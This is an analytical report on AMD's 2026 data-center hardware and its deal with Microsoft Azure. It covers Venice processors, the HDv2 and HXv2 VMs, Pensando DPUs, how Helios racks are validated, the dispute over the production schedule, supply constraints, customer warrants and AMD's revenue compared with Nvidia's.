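In its launch slides, AMD (2026) estimates that Venice does 1.8 times as much work as Turin on a standard test of general computing. Since Venice has a third more cores, each core would be about 35% faster.

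Microsoft is using Venice as the host processor inside Helios and also in servers without accelerators. A host processor needs fast cores and fast links more than it needs many cores, so AMD's standard tray has the 96-core version. In the servers without accelerators, the 256-core version can run far more sandboxes at once.

AMD slightly mixes up the 256-core and 96-core processors in its slides. They list 4,600 CPU cores for Helios, which is about the total for 18 of the 256-core processors. A rack with the standard 96-core processors has 1,728 cores.

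AMD also says a Venice host can raise output on "frontier models" to as much as 1.8 times that of a Turin host. StorageReview found that this figure comes from a narrow test in which a GPU repeatedly fetched the parameters of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, from server memory. The link between CPU and GPU was the bottleneck, and Venice doubled its speed. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 60 gigabytes and would fit easily in the MI455X's 432 gigabytes of memory, so the test is weak evidence of how much Venice speeds up Helios.

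### HDv2, for data and agents

Two 256-core Venice processors have 512 cores, so one HDv2 VM evidently uses nearly all of a two-processor server. Microsoft has published slightly different specifications for the VM since July.

| | 20 July | 10 November | 12 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | Nearly 500 | More than 500 | Over 500 |
| Memory | 4 TB | 3.8 TB | 3.8 TB |
| Local storage | 32 TB | 30 TB | 32 TB |
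| Network, per second | 400 gigabits | 400 gigabits | 400 gigabits |

Cloud companies usually reserve a little of each server's capacity for their own management software. Microsoft may have decided to reserve fewer cores than it first planned, and the 4 terabytes may have been the installed memory rather than the amount customers can use. The two storage figures from November contradict each other, and the final specification could match either.

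The memory in HDv2 runs at 8,800 million transfers per second, while Venice supports up to 12,800. If Microsoft uses all 16 of each processor's memory channels, the bandwidth is about 1.1 terabytes per second per processor, which is below the 1.6 that AMD advertises but still well above Turin's.

OpenAI worked with Microsoft on HDv2, which is part of the July announcement. Rafael Dietrich, who plans OpenAI's CPU and storage capacity, said that more cores let the company split data preparation into more jobs, as long as each job has enough memory. He said the same balance between cores and memory matters when many coding agents build and test software at once. HDv2 has about 7.5 gigabytes of memory per core. Dietrich's comments don't show that OpenAI will use the Helios racks.

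Microsoft says one HDv2 VM can run about twice as many sandboxes as the next-best machine on the market and complete up to 1.7 times as much agent work. If both figures describe the same test, each sandbox runs about 15% slower than on the other machine. Microsoft calls its measurements preliminary, and it uses a standard test of whole-number arithmetic as a stand-in because agent work has no accepted benchmark. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a website to respond would gain much less from faster cores.

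The same machine suits engineering and financial simulations that need a lot of arithmetic. Microsoft expects most of these simulations to fit in a single VM, so customers would not have to split them across several machines.

### The data-preparation benchmark

In its 12 November post, Microsoft reported that a program running on Venice prepared a 1.3-terabyte dataset for AI training in about 37 minutes, 49% less than the about 73 minutes the next-best configuration took.

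The 37-minute result came from a preproduction AMD system with two Venice processors. Microsoft used that result to estimate HDv2's performance. The real VM could be slower, because Azure reserves some cores and virtualization adds a little overhead. It could also be faster, since production chips and software often improve on early versions.

The result also suggests why core counts matter so much here. The test system processed about 0.6 gigabytes per second, while HDv2's network connection can deliver 50 gigabytes per second, enough to load the whole dataset in 26 seconds. A faster network would therefore have made almost no difference.

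AI developers prepare much larger datasets than this. At the same rate, one HDv2 machine would take about 20 days to process a petabyte (1,000 terabytes), compared with 39 on the next-best configuration. If the work divides evenly, a hundred machines could finish in under five hours, compared with more than nine. HDv2 would save money only if its hourly price is less than about twice that of the next-best configuration.

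### HXv2, for designing chips

According to Microsoft, HXv2 will have 176 Venice cores running at more than 5 gigahertz, with either nearly 2 or nearly 4 terabytes of memory. The larger memory option has about 22 gigabytes per core, three times as much as HDv2.

Before a company pays to manufacture a chip, its engineers simulate the design to find mistakes. The simulator works out how signals change from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. Each step depends on the one before, so adding processor cores does little to speed up a single simulation, while a faster processor clock shortens every step. The simulator also reads from scattered parts of a very large description of the chip. If the data it needs is not in the processor's cache, the core has to wait for main memory.

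Venice-X is a version of AMD's Venice processor with extra cache memory stacked on it, a technique AMD calls 3D V-Cache. StorageReview lists 1,152 megabytes of cache for Venice-X. Across 96 cores, that is 12 megabytes per core, about three times as much as in the standard versions. Microsoft says each HXv2 core can use 50% more cache than a core in the current HX series, which it launched with AMD in 2023.

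HXv2 also has an 800-gigabit InfiniBand connection, twice as fast as HDv2's network. The connection matters more for scientific and engineering models that span many machines than for chip design, where engineers often run thousands of separate simulations that exchange little data.

AMD is a major customer of the HX series, so Microsoft buys processors from AMD and rents some of them back to it. Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, said the company uses such machines to design future EPYC processors and Instinct accelerators.

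### What a data processing unit does

For every packet that a customer's VM sends, the cloud has to check the customer's security rules, find the packet's destination and keep different customers' traffic apart. TechRadar's *Microsoft dips toes into DPU with Azure Boost* explains that CPUs struggle to manage data from millions of network connections. DPUs have circuits designed for this.

Azure originally did this work in software on each server's CPU, which used up cores that it could otherwise have rented out. Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Cloud Network Services at Production Scale with SONiC DASH SmartSwitch*, describe how Microsoft moved it to shared hardware. Their newest design is a network switch, built by Cisco, with up to eight of AMD's Pensando DPUs inside. A packet from one VM to another travels as follows:

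1. The sending server's network card wraps the packet in an outer address that leads to the switch.
2. The switch's main chip recognizes the address and passes the packet to the DPU responsible for that VM.
3. If the packet starts a new connection, the DPU's own small CPU checks the rules, finds the destination and saves the result in a table.
4. For later packets, the DPU's fixed circuits look up the saved result, which is much faster.
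5. The DPU gives the packet a new outer address and sends it on.

Wu and colleagues measured 1.53 terabits per second and 19.2 million new connections per second for the whole switch. Azure's old software handled on the order of 100,000 new connections per second on each core, so matching the switch's connection rate would take roughly 190 cores.

Microsoft's previous system, Sirius, also used Pensando DPUs, but in separate racks with their own servers and switches. Many data center rows had no room for an extra rack. By putting the DPUs in switches that the data center needs anyway, Microsoft made the system about 1.8 times as power-efficient and 2.7 times as space-efficient.

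The new design also makes Microsoft less dependent on AMD. Sirius relied on its supplier's own programming tools, and Wu and colleagues write that major updates took 6 to 12 months on average. The new switch follows a common specification that AMD, Cisco, Nvidia and others helped develop. Microsoft can therefore move more easily to another company's DPUs if they support the specification.

Customers can also benefit directly. Azure uses Pensando DPUs in a service that speeds up virtual firewalls and load balancers, according to Techzine's *AMD gets a big customer for SmartNICs with Azure*. In a conference presentation, Cisco (2024) gave the example of a load balancer that needed 30 CPU cores without the service and 8 with it.

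The July agreement extends Azure's use of Pensando, though AMD's wording is a little unclear. AMD says Azure deploys the DPUs in "AMD AI backend networking infrastructure" and in some Azure services. "Backend" normally means the scale-out network, which uses Vulcano cards in AMD's standard Helios design. The Salina DPUs in that design secure traffic to the rest of the data center and speed up access to storage. Microsoft may have arranged its racks differently, or AMD may be using "DPU" loosely for all its Pensando chips.

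### Azure Boost

Azure Boost, Microsoft's offloading system, includes network cards and a DPU that Microsoft designed, so Microsoft competes with AMD in network chips as well as in accelerators and processors.

Normally, when a program sends data to another machine, the operating system copies and packages it first. Microsoft's *Announcing Public Preview of Guest RDMA for Azure Boost* (2026) describes a new feature that lets a program in a VM hand the transfer directly to the Azure Boost card, which reduces delays and frees the CPU for other work.

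AMD says the two companies are integrating its chips with Azure Boost to improve "networking performance, efficiency and connection processing". The reference to connection processing suggests that Azure Boost moves data in and out of each server while Pensando DPUs track connections in shared switches. Neither company has confirmed this or said how much faster the combination will be.

### What customers could use by December 2026

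AMD made the larger Venice processors generally available on 10 November, and server makers were already shipping machines with them, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Makes Zen 6 EPYC Chips Available as Cloud Services Advance* (2026). Microsoft began taking requests to join the HDv2 preview the same day and called Azure the first cloud to offer access to Venice.

HXv2 will probably take much longer. Microsoft has not named the processor, but its stacked cache and clock speed above 5 gigahertz both match Venice-X. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *AMD EPYC Verano "Highest Frequency" & Venice-X "3D V-Cache" CPUs* that AMD confirmed in July that Venice-X would launch in 2027. StorageReview puts the launch in the second half of that year. Microsoft could open a preview with early chips before then.

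| Item | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Venice processors | Larger versions on sale; smaller ones due in the first half of 2027 |
| HDv2 | Preview, by application |
| HXv2 | Announced, with no date |
| Pensando DPUs | In use in Azure |
| Azure Boost | In use; direct transfers from VMs in preview |
| Integration of Azure Boost with AMD's chips | Under way in July, with no completion date |

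Azure is also adding Venice machines that were not part of the July announcement. In his Ignite post, Kishan lists two more series, DHasv8 and EHasv8, which are in preview and suit agents and document search. He recommends Microsoft's own Cobalt 200 processor for much the same work. Cobalt 200 was generally available in 14 regions by 20 November, and its users include OpenAI. Venice has the advantage of running software written for the x86 processors in most existing servers, while customers may need to rebuild their programs for Cobalt, which uses the Arm design.

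## How does a Helios rack become an Azure service, and how far had this got by December 2026?

Microsoft had its first Helios racks running by early November 2026, but it does not seem to have opened them to Azure customers by early December. Its engineers first have to get each rack working, connect many racks into a cluster and test the whole cluster under load. *From Silicon to Service* (Bhamare and Daly, 2026), published on Microsoft's engineering blog on 13 November, describes this process.

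### Making the rack fit the building

Before the chips exist, AMD's engineers test the rack's cooling with hot plates placed where the processors and accelerators will go, according to The Next Platform's *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track*. Later they test every component, then the assembled rack. They also test the shipping process, because the rack weighs well over a tonne and has to survive the journey.

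Microsoft works with AMD on the rack's power, cooling and dimensions from the start. Mistakes here are expensive because software updates can't fix a rack that overloads its power supply or leaves technicians no room to pull out a tray. Azure's version has the same number of accelerators and processors and the same amount of HBM4 as AMD's standard design.

Microsoft says the joint work lets it install the racks in its data centers "without retrofitting". Many older buildings cannot house a Helios rack, so this presumably refers to sites that Microsoft has already equipped for liquid-cooled AI racks.

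### One tested set of software

A Helios rack needs firmware (the built-in software that starts each component), an operating system, accelerator drivers, network card drivers, and diagnostic tools. These change often, especially on new hardware, and a driver that works with one version of the firmware may fail with the next. Three versions of each would make 243 possible combinations.

Microsoft therefore chooses one version of each, tests them together and installs the same set everywhere. Bhamare and Daly call this set a baseline. If one rack fails while its neighbors run the same software without trouble, the likely cause is a faulty part. If many racks start to fail after an update, engineers can compare the new set with the old one.

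The baseline also has to meet Azure's security rules. Secure boot lets a machine start only software that has an approved digital signature, and drivers need signatures too. An early driver that works on a lab machine without these checks might not load in a data center.

### From first power-on to real models

Microsoft's lab first receives a few systems whose design is still changing. Engineers test what they can, fix the problems they find and test again.

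Engineers first try to get each system to start reliably, find all its devices and report whether they are healthy. Suppose an accelerator fails to appear on one start in twenty. The chip may be fine, but its driver may sometimes load before the firmware is ready. Problems like this would make the results of any longer test unreliable, so engineers have to solve them first.

Microsoft next runs microbenchmarks, short tests that each measure one thing, such as arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth or the speed of a transfer between two accelerators. It uses AMD's TransferBench for copies between chips and a set of tests for RCCL, AMD's communication library. AMD has measured 20 terabytes per second from an MI455X's memory, so an accelerator that reaches only 15 has a problem. The cause is probably a driver or a setting if every accelerator in the rack is equally slow, and more likely the accelerator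 itself or its firmware if only one is slow.

Engineers then run training and inference on many accelerators at once. A chip can pass every short test and still slow down when its arithmetic circuits, memory and network links are all busy for hours. Although AMD says Azure's racks are for inference, training is a useful test because it uses all of these parts heavily at once.

Other tests check that the rack works with Azure's management systems, which keep an inventory of devices, monitor their health, install updates and recover from failures. If those systems failed to detect a broken accelerator, Azure could assign a customer's job to it.

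### The network between the racks

A two-tier Ethernet network owned by Microsoft connects the racks. In a typical two-tier network, the accelerators' network cards plug into a first tier of leaf switches, each of which connects to every switch in a second tier, the spine. Data for a distant rack goes from a leaf switch to a spine switch and then to another leaf switch, so it never passes through more than three switches.

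The number of ports on each switch limits the size of the network. If every switch has *n* ports, a leaf switch can use half of them for network cards and half for the spine, and the spine can join *n* leaf switches:

*largest number of connections at full speed = n × n ÷ 2*

Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, the switch chip AMD uses inside Helios, can provide 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second, enough for 8,192 network cards, or 57 racks with two cards per accelerator. It can instead provide 512 ports of 200 gigabits per second, which raises the limit to 131,072 connections.

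AMD's Vulcano network cards can use this by splitting one 800-gigabit connection into four. Shan and colleagues describe a cluster in which each accelerator has two cards and therefore eight connections, each to a separate network called a plane. Each plane has two tiers, with 512 leaf switches and 256 spine switches. The eight planes use 6,144 switches and connect about 131,000 accelerators, enough to fill 1,820 racks. If one plane fails, each accelerator loses only an eighth of its bandwidth to other racks. Azure's network may have a different layout, but in this design two tiers are enough for a very large cluster.

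Inference can use this network even when the model fits in one rack. Some operators use one group of accelerators to read prompts and another to write answers, so that long prompts don't hold up other users' answers. The key-value cache then has to move from the first group to the second. Shan and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1's cache for an 8,192-token prompt takes up about 290 megabytes. At the full speed of two network cards, moving it to another rack would take about 1.5 milliseconds.

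A single rack is enough to test drivers, memory and the links between its own accelerators, but many network faults appear only when several racks are connected and busy. For example, a technician may have plugged a cable into the wrong switch, two large transfers may take the same link while other links are idle, or dozens of accelerators may send data to one accelerator at once and overload the switch in front of it.

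Vulcano cards reduce such congestion by spreading each transfer's packets across the available paths and avoiding busy ones. Packets can then arrive out of order, so the receiving card writes each one directly to its proper place in memory. Engineers cannot properly test this until many racks compete for the same paths.

Racks in a cluster can also affect each other through the building they share, so Bhamare and Daly treat power delivery, cooling, cabling and software versions as parts of the system under test.

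### Burn-in and repair

The last stage before customers can use the installed cluster is burn-in, a period of long, demanding tests. Microsoft locks the approved hardware and software configuration, then uses its open-source tool, SuperBench, to run many of the lab's tests automatically on thousands of accelerators.

Testing many racks matters because some faults are rare. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10,000 hours of use per accelerator. Engineers testing one rack for a day would have about a 16% chance of seeing it, but with 50 racks they would see it about nine times. A customer using 50 racks would encounter it at the same rate, so Microsoft needs to find it first.

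Long runs also reveal heat problems. A partly blocked cooling channel may make no difference for ten minutes, but after several hours the accelerator could overheat and slow down.

Microsoft tests the network with collective operations such as AllReduce and AllGather. In an AllReduce, each accelerator starts with its own list of numbers and finishes with the sum of all the lists. In an AllGather, each starts with one piece of the data and finishes with the whole.

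These operations are good at exposing a single slow accelerator. Suppose engineers choose one accelerator in each of 100 racks and have them add up 10 gigabytes of data. In a common method that passes data around a ring, each accelerator sends almost 20 gigabytes, which takes about a tenth of a second with two network cards. If one accelerator has lost a card, it takes twice as long, and the other 99 have to wait for it. Engineers can repeat the test on smaller groups until they find the slow accelerator.

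Technicians replace the faulty parts, and Microsoft checks that each new part responds and works with the rest of the system. A new network card could pass its own health check even though its cable leads to the wrong switch. Microsoft repeats these checks after maintenance for as long as the cluster is in service.

### The dispute over AMD's schedule

In February 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast that AMD would produce only engineering samples and small numbers of Helios racks in the second half of the year. Because of manufacturing delays, it expected mass production and the "first production tokens" (output from real use rather than tests) only by the second quarter of 2027.

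AMD denied any delay. Anush Elangovan, who leads its software development, replied on X that the assessment was "still wrong" and that Helios was "on target for 2H 2026", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. Forrest Norrod, who ran AMD's data center business, told investors he was "highly confident of ramping Helios in high volume in the second half". He also rejected a rumor that the racks had a heat problem, saying AMD had resolved that risk long before.

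The Next Platform doubted the forecast partly because AMD had not mentioned a delay in its results on 3 February, and securities rules would have required it to disclose a serious one. This is some evidence for AMD's side, but AMD's public target was a six-month window, so its internal schedule could have slipped by several weeks without AMD missing the target.

Tom's Hardware wondered whether UALink was the cause, since the chip company Astera Labs did not expect UALink platforms to ramp up until 2027. This explanation is unlikely, because SemiAnalysis was already describing the version of Helios that uses Ethernet switches.

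On 23 July, AMD said Helios was in full production and would start shipping in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). AMD also said OpenAI expected to bring its first racks online from the fourth quarter.

Two days later, Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported that AMD was struggling to build the racks. They blamed the wiring, not heat, which is consistent with Norrod's denial of a thermal problem.

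One difficulty was the large number of "flyover" cables, which carry signals above the circuit boards inside the trays. Each compute tray has up to 12 between its accelerators and network cards, packed in beside power cables and coolant tubes. The switch trays add another 1,728 per rack, bringing the total to more than 1,900. If one cable in a thousand were faulty or badly seated, a rack would have about two bad cables on average, and only one rack in seven would have none. Nvidia had similar trouble with its GB200 and GB300 racks and removed these cables from Vera Rubin, but by the time Nvidia announced the change, it was too late for AMD to do the same with Helios.

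Signals also weaken on the copper path between the accelerators and the switches. AMD uses retimers, chips that receive a weak signal and send out a clean copy. Shan and colleagues count more than 550 per rack, covering up to 85% of the links. The 85% figure comes from Meta's version of the rack, so Azure's may need a different number of retimers. Retimers add cost and power use, and engineers have to tune them when they start up a rack.

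Shan and colleagues also reported reliability problems with the backplane, the cabling at the back of the rack that connects the trays. They relied on information from suppliers and their own engineering analysis, and AMD has not published figures that would confirm or refute their account. But the problems they describe are specific and believable for a company's first rack-scale product.

### What had happened by December

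On 4 August, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that Helios was beginning to ramp up (AMD, 2026). On 3 November, she told investors that AMD had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" during the third quarter (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She said Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks online and that customers were running their latest models on them. This was around when OpenAI had expected to start, and AMD had kept its July promise to ship to Microsoft in the second half of the year.

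"In volume" referred to the accelerators, while Su spoke only of customers' "first" complete racks. *AMD expands server CPU ambitions* (Hsiao, 2026) likewise describes the quarter's Helios deliveries as the first revenue shipments, meaning the first customers paid for. AMD could have sent thousands of accelerators to rack builders by September while its customers had only a few working racks each.

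A rack can also be online without doing useful work. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta was still testing its early systems. Testing can involve running the latest models, so the report is consistent with what Su said.

Su expected deployments of Helios racks to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro began shipping their own versions, and Supermicro started in early November, according to Peddie. But she said Helios production was still at an early stage, according to a translated transcript in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

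On 12 November, nine days after Su's statement, Microsoft still described the MI455X as "coming to Azure". Bhamare and Daly's post the next day was about preparing ND MI455X v7 for customers. No announcement of a preview or general availability seems to have followed by early December.

| Stage | AMD's customers in general | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped | Accelerators from the third quarter; Supermicro's racks from early November | Yes, by 3 November |
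| Online | First racks at five named customers by 3 November | Yes, its first racks |
| Serving customers | Customers are running their latest models, but some of this is testing | No sign of VMs for rent; use in Microsoft's own products unknown |
| In volume | Yes for accelerators, according to AMD; less clear for racks | No figures |

AMD reported volume shipments of the accelerator by September, although SemiAnalysis had predicted in February that there would be only samples and small production runs in 2026. AMD also told investors that its AI revenue would overtake its server processor revenue in the fourth quarter. That would be hard to achieve with a few trial racks, although AI revenue also includes older accelerators.

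The prediction about production tokens could still prove right for Azure. There is no public evidence that a Microsoft customer had received an answer from a Helios rack by early December, though Microsoft could have been using the racks for Copilot or for models it sells by the token without announcing it. If Microsoft opens ND MI455X v7 in the first quarter of 2027, that will be only a few months earlier than SemiAnalysis' date.

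AMD was right that Helios would ship in 2026. Norrod's promise of "high volume" in the second half is harder to judge, because neither he nor SemiAnalysis put a number on volume and much of the increase Su described was to come in the last quarter. AMD's shipments in that quarter will show whether the racks, like the accelerators, reached volume production. Customers had only their first racks in early November, which fits SemiAnalysis' July account of a slow start, so that account held up better than the February forecast.

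### Memory, packaging and wafers

Demand exceeded AMD's supply, according to Eastmoney's summary of the November call. Kovar reported that Su said AMD was working with suppliers to secure enough wafers, substrates (the boards under the chips), advanced packaging and memory.

Each MI455X uses 12 stacks of HBM4 memory, so one Helios rack needs 864. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack needs 576, because each Rubin GPU uses eight. But AMD can use some stacks that would be too slow for Rubin, because each data connection in the MI455X's memory carries 7.6 gigabits per second, compared with 10.7 in Rubin's. Shan and colleagues report that memory makers at first struggled to reach Nvidia's speed but had solved the problem by July.

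AMD's newer MI450X has only eight memory stacks, but Peddie lists the same total bandwidth as for the MI455X, 23.3 terabytes per second. Each connection would then have to carry about 11.4 gigabits per second, even more than in Rubin. AMD would need a third fewer stacks but would have to find faster ones. AMD has not said when the MI450X will ship.

Ordinary memory is scarce too. AMD had planned to attach up to a terabyte of slower memory directly to each MI455X, or up to 72 terabytes per rack, but dropped this. Shan and colleagues believe it did so because supply was tight. Without that memory, a rack has less room for key-value caches that don't fit in HBM.

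Packaging is a limit because the MI455X is so large. TSMC's module for it covers about 4,700 square millimeters, 5.5 times the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for at most 14 modules, and in practice fewer, so packaging the accelerators for one rack takes more than five wafers.

The MI455X's arithmetic chiplets need 2-nanometer wafers, which Nvidia does not compete for, since Shan and colleagues say all competing accelerators use TSMC's 3-nanometer process. AMD's other chiplets also need 3-nanometer wafers, so the two companies compete for those.

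The quantities will be much larger in 2027. A questioner on AMD's November call referred to roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027. If all that power went to Helios racks, it would supply about 12,000, containing some 880,000 accelerators and more than 10 million stacks of HBM4. The actual number would be lower, because cooling and other equipment also use power and some customers will buy smaller versions.

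Meta is one of those customers. According to Shan and colleagues, most of its orders as of July were for a version of the accelerator with half the arithmetic chiplets and six shorter memory stacks. The height of the stacks suggests about 144 gigabytes per accelerator, a third of the normal amount. This leaves more memory and more 2-nanometer chips for Microsoft and the others, unless Meta switches to the full version, as Shan and colleagues urge it to do.

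Su said that customers had expanded their plans since the summer and that AMD had obtained more supply to match. She also said AMD knew which data centers would receive its accelerators in 2027. AMD has not published how it will divide them among customers, so Microsoft's share is unknown.

A shortage of racks would also slow Microsoft's testing. Burn-in on 2,000 accelerators requires 28 racks and the network that connects them. Bhamare and Daly write that hardware availability affects the order of their work, and that a single rack lets them make progress on software while they wait for more. Microsoft could therefore have racks online for months before it has enough to test a cluster and open it to customers.

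## What does the deal do for AMD's position in the AI chip market?

Microsoft is a large, financially strong Helios customer that can rent the racks out to other companies, and AMD has not announced that it will give Microsoft any shares in return. But AMD's growth in 2027 depends more on OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, which have made commitments measured in gigawatts. Even if AMD meets its forecasts, its data center business could earn about as much in all of 2027 as Nvidia's did in one quarter of 2026.

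### The other large Helios customers

The table covers the five customers that AMD said had their first Helios racks online by early November 2026.

| Customer | Announced | Size | Start | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 accelerators at first | Third quarter of 2026 | None announced |
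| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Microsoft | 20 July 2026 | Not disclosed | Second half of 2026 | None announced |
| Anthropic | 22 July 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts | First racks online by November 2026 | No warrant announced; AMD is investing in Anthropic |

The sizes of AMD's deals are hard to compare. OpenAI's 6 gigawatts will take years to deploy and include later generations of AMD accelerators, with the first gigawatt planned for the second half of 2026. Anthropic's 2 gigawatts is a maximum, while Oracle's 50,000 accelerators are an initial deployment.

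Meta may buy less than its maximum. As of July, most of its orders were for the smaller version of the accelerator, which Meta's engineers chose for recommending posts and videos. Shan and colleagues report that TBD Lab, a newer Meta group that builds large AI models, has no interest in this version. They expect the lab to prefer Nvidia's Vera Rubin unless AMD persuades Meta to take the full MI455X.

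AMD is also investing its own cash in customers. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* that AMD has committed $5 billion to Anthropic and invested $1 billion in a Meta share offering in October. These investments give AMD a stake in the customer, the reverse of a warrant, which gives the customer a stake in AMD.

### How a warrant works as a discount

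A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a set price. If that price is close to zero, a customer that earns warrants by buying racks is in effect getting money back.

Suppose a customer agrees to buy $10 billion of racks, and AMD gives it a warrant for 10 million shares at one cent each. The customer earns a quarter of the shares each time it buys a quarter of the racks. The warrant works as a discount on the racks, and the size of that discount depends on AMD's share price when the customer sells the shares.

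| AMD share price | Value of the shares | Net cost of the racks | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2 billion | $8 billion | 20% |
| $500 | $5 billion | $5 billion | 50% |
| $1,000 | $10 billion | Nothing | 100% |

AMD still receives $10 billion in cash for the racks. Its existing shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller part of the company afterwards.

AMD had about 1.63 billion shares in mid-2026. If OpenAI and Meta earned all 320 million shares, existing shareholders would own about 84% of the company. AMD would have to be worth about 20% more for each of their shares to keep its value. AMD presumably expects the orders to add more than that, by bringing in revenue and showing other buyers that its racks work.

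### Could OpenAI get its racks for nothing?

Shan and colleagues estimate that the shares could repay OpenAI and Meta up to 105% of what they spend, and write that AMD is "practically giving away Helios racks". To get the full amount, the customer has to buy enough computing power and AMD's share price has to reach $600. On 20 July the price was $503.57, so it still had to rise 19%.

The 105% figure also depends on what the racks cost. At $600 per share, 160 million shares are worth $96 billion, which is 105% of the price only if 6 gigawatts of racks cost about $91 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. At the reported price of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack, a gigawatt of Helios racks costs $20 billion to $22 billion, and the shares would repay 71–78% of that cost.

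Part of the difference may come from cooling and other equipment, which use some of each gigawatt that would otherwise power racks. OpenAI may also pay less than the reported price. The discount is very large by either calculation, but it is a best case, because OpenAI would receive the shares over several years and could push the share price down if it sold them quickly.

AMD records a liability for the customer warrants and revalues it as conditions change. When AMD's share price rises, the liability grows because the shares it may have to hand over become more valuable. In the third quarter of 2026, AMD recorded a $1.097 billion change in the value of this liability (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). That equals 45% of its $2.428 billion net income for the quarter under standard US accounting rules (GAAP).

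The change involves no cash, and AMD leaves it out of the adjusted "non-GAAP" profit it also reports, as Eastmoney explains. This makes it easier to see how the business is doing, since swings in the share price don't reflect how many racks AMD sold that quarter. But giving away shares is still a cost to shareholders, and the adjusted profit of $3.471 billion doesn't show what AMD may be paying for its largest orders.

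### From gigawatts to racks and dollars

A Helios rack draws up to 245 kilowatts, and Mujtaba gives its price as $5 million to $5.5 million. These two figures are enough for a rough conversion:

*number of racks = power ÷ 245 kilowatts*

*cost = number of racks × $5 million to $5.5 million*

Because Microsoft has not disclosed the size of its order, the two Azure rows below are only illustrations.

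| Deployment | Power | Racks | Accelerators | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, if Microsoft buys 100 racks | 25 megawatts | 100 | 7,200 | $0.50–0.55 billion |
| Oracle's first deployment | 170 megawatts | 694 | 50,000 | $3.5–3.8 billion |
| Azure, if Microsoft buys 1,000 racks | 245 megawatts | 1,000 | 72,000 | $5.0–5.5 billion |
| Anthropic's maximum | 2 gigawatts | 8,200 | 588,000 | $41–45 billion |
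| OpenAI's total | 6 gigawatts | 24,500 | 1.8 million | $122–135 billion |

The estimates in the gigawatt rows are probably too high, because they assume all the power goes to the racks and the customer gets no discount. The prices of later generations will also differ. AMD won't receive all of this money, since companies such as HPE and Dell build and sell some of the racks.

Customers also pay for the network between racks, which Shan and colleagues estimate costs about $8,000 per accelerator in a very large cluster, or $576,000 per rack. The reported rack price may already include part of this cost, such as the network cards.

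An order of 100 racks would be little more than a trial for a company of Microsoft's size. It would bring AMD revenue equal to about 6% of its data center revenue in the third quarter of 2026. An order of 1,000 racks would bring in about 60%, though AMD would probably deliver it over several quarters.

Microsoft could easily afford the larger order of 1,000 racks, which would cost $5 billion to $5.5 billion, or about 3% of the $175 billion it expected to spend on capital equipment and buildings in 2026. Matching Anthropic's maximum would take about a quarter of that budget. That is a lot for a company that also buys from Nvidia and makes its own chips, but not impossible over two or three years. Microsoft's order could be anywhere from a small fraction of Anthropic's to about the same size.

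### AMD's revenue and Nvidia's

AMD's revenue has risen every quarter in 2026, mostly because of its data center business, which sells both server processors and AI accelerators.

| Quarter of 2026 | Total revenue | Data center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | $10.3 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Second | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third | $13.4 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Fourth (AMD's forecast) | About $17 billion | No separate forecast |

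AMD's data center revenue in the third quarter was 97% higher than a year earlier. If the company meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its total revenue for 2026 will be about $52 billion, compared with the $34.6 billion that AMD (2026) reported for 2025.

AMD expects faster growth in 2027. TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) quotes Lisa Su, the chief executive, as saying revenue will "grow more than 80%". Jean Hu, the chief financial officer, expects the data center business to bring in more than 80% of that revenue. These forecasts imply total revenue of at least $94 billion and data center revenue of at least $75 billion.

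A rough estimate of the AI part takes three steps:

1. If AMD's other businesses hold steady in the fourth quarter, its data center business will earn about $12 billion in that quarter and $33 billion in 2026 as a whole.
2. AMD expects its server processor revenue to double in 2027. If processors account for 50–60% of the $33 billion, they will bring in $33 billion to $40 billion in 2027.
3. That leaves $35 billion to $42 billion of the $75 billion for AI accelerators and racks.

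This fits Su's suggestion in August that an estimate of about $30 billion for AMD's 2027 accelerator revenue was too cautious (Wang, 2026, *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue may be too low*).

AMD's forecast is well below what its planned deployments would cost at the full rack price. The roughly 3 gigawatts planned for 2027 would power about 12,000 racks, costing $61 billion to $67 billion. AMD could therefore meet its forecast even if some racks were late, customers paid less than the reported price, or Meta kept buying the smaller version.

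Nvidia is still far ahead. Its data center revenue was $75.2 billion in the quarter that Harris cited in July, almost nine times AMD's third-quarter figure. Nvidia's figure is also about two quarters older, so the gap was probably wider by the autumn. AMD's forecast implies $75 billion for all of 2027, which would only match Nvidia's revenue for that single quarter.

The gap in AI alone is even larger. AMD doesn't expect its AI revenue to pass its server processor revenue until the fourth quarter, so AI brought in no more than about half of the $8.5 billion in the third quarter. That would make Nvidia's data center business at least 17 times as large as AMD's AI business, although Nvidia's figure includes some processors and networking equipment.

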